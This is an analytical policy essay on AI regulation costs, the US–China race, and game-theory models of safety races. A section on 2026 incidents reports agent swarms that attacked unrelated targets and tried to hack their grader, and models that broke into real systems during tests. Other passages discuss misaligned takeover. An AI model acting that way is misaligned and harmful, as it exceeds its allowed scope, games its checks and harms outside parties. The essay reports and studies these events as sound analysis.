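*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviewed studies of the GDPR and found that most showed harm to firms, with small firms often hurt more. The evidence on innovation was more mixed. In a survey of German companies, 35 per cent said that data protection rules hampered their innovation and 4.7 per cent said the rules helped it, while another study found a 30 per cent rise in patents among IT service firms, though with a wide margin of error. Johnson also warns that a clean comparison is hard to find, because American firms with European customers have to comply too, and some apply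 the rules worldwide. The studies understate the law's effect if it also slowed American firms, but may overstate it if an unrelated shock hit Europe's economy after the law took effect in May 2018.

### The estimates for the AI Act

Before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it paid for a study of what the law would cost. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2022) found that compliance could add up to 17 per cent to the cost of an AI system, the figure both sides have argued over since.

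Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), a response by the study's own researchers, objected that he had apparently applied the 17 per cent to all AI spending. They had meant it as an upper limit for high-risk systems whose makers were not already doing any of the required work, and had assumed that only 10 per cent of systems would be high-risk. On that assumption, the average cost across all AI spending is at most 1.7 per cent, and Mueller's €31 billion falls to about €3 billion.

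In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended his figure by saying that it included the cost of a quality management system, the documented procedures that the Act requires from makers of high-risk systems. Commission officials had left this out because most companies already had one. But he agreed that the dispute depended on what share of systems would count as high-risk. The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent, which gives an average cost of roughly 0.9 to 2.6 per cent at most. His total looks much too high unless the real share is several times larger.

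His argument about small firms is stronger. CEPS estimated that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. An established maker of medical devices probably has one already, but a new company with ten employees does not, and getting one could cost it as much as several engineers' salaries. Mueller's figure for a small firm, up to €400,000, is close to the sum of CEPS's highest set-up cost and one year's maintenance. A 2025 study by the German AI Association put operating costs at €300,000 a year and certification at more than €200,000, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The association represents companies that would have to pay, but its numbers are not far from those of the Commission's own consultants.

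The European Commission later conceded part of the case. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the Act's postponement, said that delays in putting the Act into practice could significantly raise compliance costs and slow innovation. The Commission expected its changes to save €297 million to €433 million and to help smaller companies in particular. The savings are roughly what Meta plans to spend on AI infrastructure in a day, so they are unlikely to affect who builds the best models, but they could keep many small firms in business. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) put the savings from its wider set of digital reforms at up to €5 billion by 2029.

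### Differing state laws and the AI nobody tries

American companies say that differing state laws impose a similar burden, though they seldom estimate its size. Europe's experience suggests that the burden is real. The EU wrote the GDPR partly to replace differing national privacy laws, but national authorities still enforced it differently, and Jia, Jin and Wagman suggest that the resulting uncertainty discouraged some investors. A company that sells hiring software across the United States can face different statutes as well as different enforcers. It has to pay lawyers to read each law even if it decides to follow the strictest one everywhere.

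A frontier developer has fewer laws to reconcile, and they resemble one another. If it follows the shorter of the California and New York reporting deadlines, it meets both. The case for preemption is therefore much stronger for rules on how AI is used than for rules on developers.

Astral Codex Ten argues that safety rules cost little, but that Colorado-type rules could do real harm in the competition with China. They require organisations with no compliance department to carry out assessments, send notices and handle appeals. Some small businesses might never adopt AI, and a large company with good lawyers might take over a market because customers are afraid to try anyone else. The blog offers no measurements, but the GDPR studies make the worry plausible.

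Rules can also encourage people to use a technology by making it safer to trust. Navigating AI Risks gives the example of credit cards. In 1974 Congress limited how much cardholders could lose to fraud. More people trusted the cards, and the payment networks, which now had to bear the losses, developed neural networks to detect fraud, one of the technology's first commercial uses. An AI rule will probably have this effect only if it addresses something customers fear. A patient may be more willing to rely on a tested diagnostic system, but few people will use AI more because a company has filed an annual impact assessment.

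### Can regulation pay for itself?

In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules push companies to innovate, and that the innovations can offset some or all of the cost of complying. Abiri relies on this argument, known as the Porter hypothesis, when he says that regulation often speeds up innovation.

The research Abiri cites supports a more modest claim. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could lead to more innovation in cleaner technologies. Abiri also cites a statistical summary of many studies by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb. He says it shows that environmental rules consistently drive innovation, but in his footnote he describes a narrower result, that strict but flexible rules typically raise productivity. This is decent evidence against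 predictions that rules will ruin an industry, but small effects on competitiveness don't show that rules help it.

The kind of innovation a rule encourages also matters. Limits on pollution lead companies to invent cleaner technology, and AI safety rules would presumably lead them to invent better tests and monitoring. Those inventions would be valuable, but most would not make models more capable, so they would add little to a country's lead. Security is an exception. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect their models' parameters from theft, and Astral Codex Ten argues that such rules could lengthen the American lead by making it harder for Chinese spies to steal models. It concludes that it is too early to say even whether safety rules help or hurt the United States in the race. The security argument is slightly overstated for SB 53, because a company can describe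 its defences without improving them.

Abiri's more direct evidence is thin. He credits California's electric car mandate with the rise of Tesla, but one success does not show how many other companies a rule held back. IBM reported that new data standards had cut by 58 per cent the time it needed to clear outside data for use. That shows the value of good procedures, which a company can adopt without a law. He also presents a survey of investors as early evidence from AI regulation, but its questions were about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

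### Why Europe lags

Europe is often cited as a warning in this dispute because it has strict digital rules and few leading AI companies. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, attributes its gap with the United States mostly to other causes. As Abiri summarises her 2024 article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, she accepts that digital regulation costs firms money, especially smaller ones. But she argues that European start-ups have more trouble raising large sums because capital markets are shallow and divided by country. She also blames bankruptcy laws that punish founders who fail, immigration rules that keep talented foreigners out, and labour laws that make it hard to hire and fire quickly.

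The timing supports Bradford. Google, Amazon and Facebook all became giants before the GDPR took effect in 2018, and Europe had produced no equivalent by then. But her argument does not refute the investment studies, which compare Europe before and after the law. Problems Europe had all along cannot explain why deals fell when they did. Europe was probably behind for the reasons she gives, and the GDPR probably made things somewhat worse for young companies that depend on data.

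A British survey that people cite as evidence of a brain drain fits her account better than theirs. Abiri quotes the industry group Tech Nation, which found that 43 per cent of British founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Britain has hardly any AI-specific rules, and in its evidence the group mentions shortages of investment and specialist talent.

### What carries over to frontier developers

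Most of this research concerns firms very unlike OpenAI or Anthropic. The GDPR hurt young, consumer-facing companies most, and Demirer and colleagues found that it raised data costs by less for larger firms and for those that use computing more intensively. Frontier developers are very large and use computing very intensively, so a comparable law should burden them only lightly. But this is an extrapolation, because the researchers left multinational companies out of their sample. The AI Act's 17 per cent figure concerns high-risk applications, so it does not apply to developers of general-purpose models, who have separate duties.

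Uncertainty is more likely to harm large companies too, because they cannot easily plan around a rule they cannot predict. The White House imposed such a rule in June 2026, when it barred two of Anthropic's models.

The finding on new apps also supports a serious argument about who will lead in the late 2030s, though it has little bearing on a lead of six to nine months. If nobody can tell which start-ups will succeed, rules that deter hundreds of them may deter one that would have reached the frontier. Legislators can address much of this problem by exempting small companies, as SB 53's compute threshold largely does.

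An order to stop training could take months off the lead. Trahan's proposed power to pause models could shorten the lead considerably if it covered training and officials used it often. But a pause would usually set the country back less than the company. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were close in capability in November 2026, so if the government had stopped one company for 90 days, the other would have kept most of the American lead.

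## Whether being first makes a country safer

An order that shortened the United States' lead by several months could still be worth giving if those months added little to the country's security. People who want light rules usually assume that a lead makes the country safer. The fullest argument that it does comes from Anthropic and Dario Amodei, who want strict rules for developers as well as an American lead.

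### The case for leading

Governments that repress their people depend on police, soldiers and informers, who sometimes refuse orders. Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that powerful AI could remove that limit. It could read a whole country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government. Drones could follow dissidents, and an AI system could shape the opinions of someone who had used it for years. Anthropic adds that China's exports of surveillance technology already help other autocrats stifle dissent.

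This is a good reason to fear for people living under such governments, but an American lead alone would not protect them. A government can spy on its citizens with a model several months behind the best. Amodei accepts that autocracies could repress their own people even if no country could overpower the others, and his first remedy is to deny those governments chips. The risk of repression is therefore a better argument for export controls than for light rules at home.

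Military power depends more on who is ahead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture and weapons research. He thinks a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Anthropic expects armed forces to deploy new AI capabilities within weeks, and expects a lead in AI to bring an advantage in chips, biotechnology and materials too. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes robot factories that turn out billions of drones.

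Anthropic also expects the countries that build the most advanced AI to shape the rules for its use everywhere. If the United States and its allies were 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, China would not match that year's models until 2029 or 2030, and democracies could settle the norms in the meantime. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is sceptical of this argument in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (ChinAI, 2026). Many Americans once expected the internet to spread democracy, but it did not liberate China, Russia or Iran. Ding thinks people who fear that Chinese AI would spread dictatorship are making the same mistake in reverse. He also points out that the American company Perplexity has offered a DeepSeek model retrained to remove its censorship, so a model does not necessarily keep the politics of the country that built it.

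### If a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos Preview

Anthropic's most concrete evidence is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026. That month, the developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs than they had fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

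Ding sees "some validity" in this. Chinese regulations on software vulnerabilities might require a developer to tell the government what such a model finds. But the regulations are unclear about which developers they cover and how serious a flaw must be to qualify, and the ministry in charge may be unable to handle the volume of reports. Ding also doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, noting that the work on Firefox found many of its systems already fairly well protected.

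The example does show that a short lead can matter. A software flaw is useful to an attacker only until someone repairs it, so defenders who get the tool first can repair many flaws before attackers have it. If forecasts are right, Chinese models will need eight to 11 months to match Mythos Preview, and defenders will have had that long to make repairs. The advantage then shrinks until the next large jump in ability.

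The Mythos Preview case does not show that light rules produced the lead, or that a testing law would have lost it. It counts somewhat against rushing, because the security came from holding the model back. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, attackers could have tried to get around its safeguards from the first day, before the flaws were fixed. The delay gave defenders a head start, although Zuckerberg warned that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's leadership.

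### From a better model to military dominance

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that if China led in AI, it could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, objects in *The Race to What?* (2026) that this skips most of the steps between a better model and military dominance. He points out that a better model does not mine minerals, build factories, generate electricity or train soldiers. He asks whether an advantage works outside benchmarks, whether it is large enough to beat the other side's countermeasures, and whether it will survive the next model release. He agrees that the United States must keep up with China, but he would worry about China being able to break into American weapons systems undetected, not about it ranking higher on a leaderboard.

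The historical evidence mostly supports his view. Ding found that electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. The best reply is that AI may speed up its own adoption. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. Ding, writing in May, allows that this could make AI different, but he still expects organisations to need time to adjust. Faster research also would not remove the need to build and supply the weapons.

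*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the benefit of being ahead depends on the size of the lead. Advocates of racing hope for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the whole world. If AI advances through numbered levels of capability, a country at level 30 might be able to overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In Amodei's analogy, the Marines have a three-year lead over the swordsmen, whereas most of the stricter estimates put the American lead at four to eight months in mid-2026. The most dramatic military claims therefore describe a gap that does not exist yet and would appear only if the leader's advantage compounded.

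A country that is behind in AI may also have nuclear weapons to deter the leader. Amodei worries that powerful AI could locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, or that a country could use surveillance and propaganda to take over others without giving them a clear moment to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against superintelligence. Neither view can be tested today, and Amodei concludes only that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

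*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises another objection. It argues that authoritarianism describes how a country treats its own people, and that other countries should worry about whether it is aggressive. The distinction is fair, and Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. But he and Anthropic also point to Chinese hacking of foreign governments and companies and to the threat to Taiwan, which are evidence of how China acts abroad. Leadership by a democracy carries a risk too. Amodei warns that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation, and that a democratic government could turn such weapons on its own citizens.

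### The dangers of trying to be first

Rendall and colleagues accept that AI could transform the balance of power, but think racing to develop it would make both countries less safe. They name three dangers: being overtaken, provoking a war and losing control of the AI.

The United States could loosen its rules and still lose. It would then have weaker safeguards and face a stronger China. But it could also lose its lead by slowing down. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that this argument against American safety laws was "absolutely correct". However, he conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company that stays ahead speeds up the whole field. Some of what a leader gains by hurrying therefore reaches its rivals.

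War is a danger partly because inspectors cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side may overestimate its own strength and expect to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence. A country that fears its rival can use AI to find its submarines and warheads has reason to keep its weapons ready to fire at the first ambiguous warning, even if the technology does not work. AI that speeds up military decisions would also leave leaders less time to call each other.

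Anthropic hopes that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression. Bauschard thinks China might instead see "a closing window". He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing could move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a lead would provoke an attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and neither country would lightly bomb the data centres of a nuclear power. The risk would be greatest if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. That is a problem for advocates of racing, because this kind of lead is also the most likely to be decisive.

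Being first would not protect a country from the last danger, losing control of AI. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals other than those its developers intended, would threaten first of all the country that built it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in 2025, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

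Many advocates of speed reply that developers can solve alignment along the way, and that researchers need the most capable models in order to study the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that alignment is only part of it. They list five ways in which AI could lead to a catastrophe on the scale of 100 million deaths:

- misaligned AI takes over;
- someone uses obedient AI to seize power;
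- a country starts a preventive war to stop a rival's AI;
- many smaller disruptions add up until society cannot recover;
- people hand over decisions to AI bit by bit until they no longer control their institutions.

Perfectly aligned AI would remove only the first of the five risks. Managing the others depends on laws, treaties and institutions, which do not develop faster when AI does. This is a strong argument against assuming that a technical lead makes a country safe, although some of the risks are much more speculative than others, and better AI might help governments manage them.

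### What light rules leave exposed

Abiri argues that deregulation weakens national security in the near, medium and long term. He borrows this division of risks from Amodei's 2023 testimony to the Senate.

Among near-term risks, Abiri worries most about cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. He thinks governments can limit both by requiring companies to disclose AI-generated content, check where content came from and pay for harm they cause. These measures would be least effective against the foreign governments that advocates of light rules worry about, because a Russian or Chinese propagandist can run an open-weight model at home, where American disclosure rules don't apply. They help mainly when the attacker's best tools are American models or platforms.

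Biological weapons are the main danger in the medium term. Until now only a few states have had the skill to make the worst of them, but Abiri expects frontier models to help much smaller groups do so. He wants governments to require that models be tested for this ability and that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders. Screening is more robust because it works whichever country's model the customer used. It also places no burden on AI developers, so a government can adopt it without giving up any of its lead in AI.

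In the long term, Abiri fears AGI that nobody can control. He says deregulation "guarantees" such systems, which is too strong, since a developer can test a model and hold it back even if the law doesn't require it. But a government that has given up the power to stop an unsafe release must rely on every leading company choosing to be careful, and a single careless one could release a system that nobody can control.

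### The break-ins and hacking tests of 2026

Events in 2026 tested some of these claims. The most serious was OpenAI's loss of control over the AI that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he adds that similar, less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at his own company.

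Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. According to its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*).

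These break-ins support stricter rules much more than they support speed. The companies involved were American, and so was Hugging Face, so being ahead meant the United States suffered these failures first. Requiring developers to cut test systems off from the internet and have someone else check the settings would probably delay them by a few days at most. The break-ins also provide a weaker argument for being first, because a Chinese laboratory could have had the same accident and kept quiet, whereas rivals everywhere can learn from what Anthropic published. That benefit depends on disclosure, which is more likely because American developers have legal duties to report incidents.

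The UK AI Security Institute's results from December support both sides of this question. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the institute's most difficult simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did in April. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because there were no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

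A country is better off if its defenders have such a model before its enemies do, which is a reason to get there first. If the lags measured so far hold, a Chinese model could reach the same level during 2027, so the defenders do not have long. But the institute ran the models with their safeguards switched off, and a thief could run a stolen copy the same way. The better the leading model is at hacking, the more the country loses if the developer fails to guard it.

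### Rules that protect the lead

The two sides of the domestic dispute have most reason to agree on security. If someone stole the best American model, the country would lose its lead on that model, and the thief could remove the safeguards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer to a scale of five security levels. A company at the highest level can withstand top-priority operations by the best-resourced states. In 2025 observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. Reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months.

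Suppose the United States leads by six months and there is a 30 per cent chance that China steals the leading model within a year. If theft wipes out the lead, the expected lead is 0.7 × 6, or 4.2 months. Now suppose a security rule delays developers by two weeks but halves the chance of theft. The expected lead becomes 0.85 × 5.5, or about 4.7 months. The rule has slowed development and lengthened the lead. These numbers are only illustrative, but the general condition is simple. If *p* is the chance of theft without the rule, *q* the chance with it, *L* the lead in months and *d* the delay, the rule helps when

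(1 − *q*)(*L* − *d*) > (1 − *p*)*L*

Even without a law, companies have reason to protect their models, but probably not enough. Strict security slows researchers down, so a company that adopts it alone may fall behind its American competitors, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on the country. A common rule would slow those competitors too. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes common security standards alongside mandatory testing, with regular attempts to break in and government help against the most capable attackers. A rule would lengthen the lead only if it required better defences, and SB 53 does not require them.

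Even a strict rule would not stop distillation, affect open-weight models or protect a data centre from a missile.

### A lead has to be spent

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both answer the charge that racing is reckless by arguing that a lead would leave time for safety work. Aschenbrenner wrote that with a healthy lead, the United States could give up some of it for extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment. Amodei wanted export controls to hold China back for a few years so that democracies could use the time to build AI more carefully. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a lead would be used this way. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China not attacking first, and then either accepting American safety terms or giving in to American pressure. It also depends on a government in Washington that treats safety as an important goal, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of one.

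The size of the lead matters as well. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of four to eight months is too short to provide that time, even if the United States uses all of it. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for could provide it, if governments can create such a lead.

If the lead is too short, or if the leader doesn't use it to make AI safer, both countries end up with the same dangerous systems a few months apart, and it matters much less which of them was first. Someone who fears Chinese power far more than AI itself can still value a lead that isn't used for safety, because it may deter China in the meantime, but such a lead doesn't protect against misaligned AI or stolen models. Premises 1 and 6, that it matters greatly who leads and that being first adds more security than light rules take away,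 are therefore both true only if the lead is long enough to use for safety and the leader uses it that way. Doing so means delaying a release or a training run while a rival is catching up, which advocates of light rules say the United States can't risk.

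## How competition can produce a race to the bottom on safety

American advocates of light rules argue that holding back is too risky while China is a close rival, and Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States. If both governments reason this way, each may take risks it would have avoided if it were sure the other would be careful.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem. All the companies would prefer that everyone took care, but each expects to do better by cutting corners. Some collective action problems benefit the public, such as a price war, where companies would all rather keep prices high but competition forces them to charge customers less. Cutting safety, by contrast, is harmful because accidents also hurt people who never bought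 the product.

Three other kinds of rivalry are easy to confuse with a race to the bottom:

- In an arms race, each country builds more weapons because its rival does. Both may handle the weapons with great care.
- In a security dilemma, the steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind, even if neither wants to attack. Rendall and colleagues fear that the prospect of superintelligence could set off an intense one.
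- In competition between jurisdictions, governments weaken their rules to attract companies or to stop them from leaving. Askell and colleagues think AI companies can move easily enough for this to happen, though they also mention research showing that such competition can raise standards.

The United States and China could both spend more on chips every year and still test every model thoroughly. They would then be in an arms race but not a race to the bottom on safety. An agreement on testing might prevent a race to the bottom without affecting the arms race.

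### A game for two countries

Suppose two countries are each building a powerful AI system, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If they choose alike, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one is fast, it always wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with a probability of 5 per cent if the winner was careful and 25 per cent if it was fast. A country gets 1 if it wins safely, *b* if its rival wins safely, and −*D* in a disaster, whoever caused it. Each country can then expect:

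- both careful: 0.95 × (1 + *b*)/2 − 0.05*D*
- fast against a careful rival: 0.75 − 0.25*D*
- careful against a fast rival: 0.75*b* − 0.25*D*
- both fast: 0.75 × (1 + *b*)/2 − 0.25*D*

| | *b* = 0, *D* = 1 | *b* = 0, *D* = 2 | *b* = 0.5, *D* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.425 | 0.375 | 0.6625 |
| Fast against a careful rival | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Careful against a fast rival | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
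| Both fast | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.3125 |

With *b* = 0 and *D* = 1, a rival's victory is worth nothing to a country, and a disaster is as bad as its own victory is good. If the rival is careful, the country gets 0.5 by going fast and 0.425 by being careful. If the rival goes fast, it gets 0.125 by going fast and −0.25 by being careful. Each country therefore goes fast whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 0.125 when they could have had 0.425. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful doesn't help by itself, because each side gains by breaking it.

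If the disaster is twice as bad, a country with a careful rival scores 0.375 by being careful and 0.25 by moving fast, so neither country has a reason to break a promise of mutual care. If its rival moves fast, a country still does better by moving fast too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Both outcomes, mutual care and mutual speed, are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. In this example, a country should be careful only if it thinks there is more than a 75 per cent chance that its rival will be.

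Raising *b* to 0.5 while leaving *D* at 1 also produces a stag hunt, and the confidence each side needs falls to about 54 per cent. So a country can become more willing to take care either because it fears disaster more or because it fears its rival's victory less. Mutual care is stable whenever *D* is greater than 1.375 − 2.375*b*.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help competitors cooperate, and four of them correspond to rows of the table. Cooperation is easier when both sides benefit greatly if both are careful, when a side gains little by being the only one to move fast, when a side loses little by being the only careful one, and when both do badly if both move fast. The fifth condition is trust, which here means the 75 or 54 per cent.

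The numbers are only illustrative, and the game is simplified. Its two players move once, know the risks exactly and start level. Real competitors can watch each other and change course, and they disagree about what is safe. Rendall and colleagues warn that in such cases the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. The game also assumes that a lone fast side always wins. One country's care therefore never makes the world safer if the other is fast, so no value of *D*, however large, makes care worthwhile on its own. If the careful side sometimes won, or its safety research also helped its rival, caution by one side would have some value.

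Even so, the game shows what many people in this dispute disagree about. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would mean permanent subjugation sets *b* very low, and someone who thinks AI disasters are science fiction sets *D* very low. Either belief makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

Some writers start from assumptions that guarantee a race to the bottom. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out the risk of disaster, so safety work can only reduce a country's security, and both countries do as little of it as possible. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in such games, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This distinction may describe the situation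 better, since two countries could agree on how to test models while still competing to build the best one.

### How the number of rivals and their secrets matter

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's system works, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

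Suppose that *n* teams compete and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Let *s* be the teams' level of safety, *e* their enmity, and μ the importance of capability relative to risk-taking. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity increases, and rises as capability becomes more important.

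The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The leader's safety level is then its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader far ahead has room to be careful, but one that knows its rival is just behind takes almost no precautions. This supports the argument for lengthening the American lead, provided that the leader uses it for safety.

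The percentages are too gloomy for anyone who thinks a disaster would be much worse than losing, because in this model it never is. In terms of the game above, Armstrong and colleagues set *D* to 0 and *b* to 1 − *e*. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that limit. They model two states that either pause work on superintelligence or race towards it, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing, and let the cost of losing control exceed the value of winning. They find four possible situations:

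- both states fear catastrophe enough to pause;
- neither does, and both race;
- both would prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, as in the stag hunt;
- the leader pauses, but the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

A mutual race is most likely when the two states are nearly level. A pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks, and when neither side is sure that anyone can build superintelligence. If Chinese developers can match each American advance within a year, as they have so far, the winner's advantage may be smaller than either government thinks, and both have less reason to race. American opponents of a slowdown fear the fourth situation, but in the model the leader still prefers to pause because it is likely to win anyway.

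Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium now seems limited. Their 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys of experts. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

### When firms can watch each other

In a race that lasts for years, a company can respond to what its rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two firms that care only about profit would ever slow down without a law requiring it. In their model, each firm can change its speed of development at any time, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens.

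If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader stops to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are stable, so firms with the same technology and interests could do either. Faster safety research and more patient firms make restraint easier.

The mathematics also gives a rough threshold for the risk. Pacing is better for both firms than racing when the effective risk per year exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β). Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the top speed of development, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they advance together at top speed. If profits would grow by 10 per cent a year and safety advances half as fast as capabilities can, the threshold is 5 per cent a year. The risk may have to be even higher before neither firm is tempted to cheat.

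Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. A firm that can hide its newest system for some time can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that knowledge increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once and cannot punish cheating. Real companies choose again with every new system, so Fudenberg and Koh are probably closer to the truth on this point. Their result supports rules that make developers disclose what their unreleased models can do.

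However, both firms must believe in the danger, and the model assumes they agree on its size. It also assumes that safety progresses at a fixed rate, though in practice companies can underfund and understaff safety work. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but a government that doubts the risk would behave like a firm in the low-risk case.

### When rules help a race and when they hurt

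Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, show that regulating a race can backfire. In their model, careful developers advance at speed 1 and careless ones at a higher speed *s*. Careless developers have a probability *p* of losing everything they have gained. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

When the prize is large and near, a group of careless developers reaches it *s* times as fast as a careful group but has a probability *p* of losing it. The careless group does better if *s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, which means *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*. But carelessness spreads whenever *p* is below a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3*s*), because a careless developer who faces a careful one takes the whole prize. If careless developers are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Rules help only when *p* is between them,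 because below 33 per cent they would hold back development that benefits the group, and above 78 per cent developers are careful without being told.

If the prize is far off, the benefits of each step along the way matter more, and careful developers usually win. Under some conditions they are too careful, and a government would do better to encourage them to take more risks.

This is a useful warning against assuming that every race needs rules, but the thresholds are a poor guide for legislators. Welfare in the model is the developers' average payoff, so a 30 per cent chance of failure can look acceptable. Anyone who also counts harm to bystanders would want rules to start at a much lower risk.

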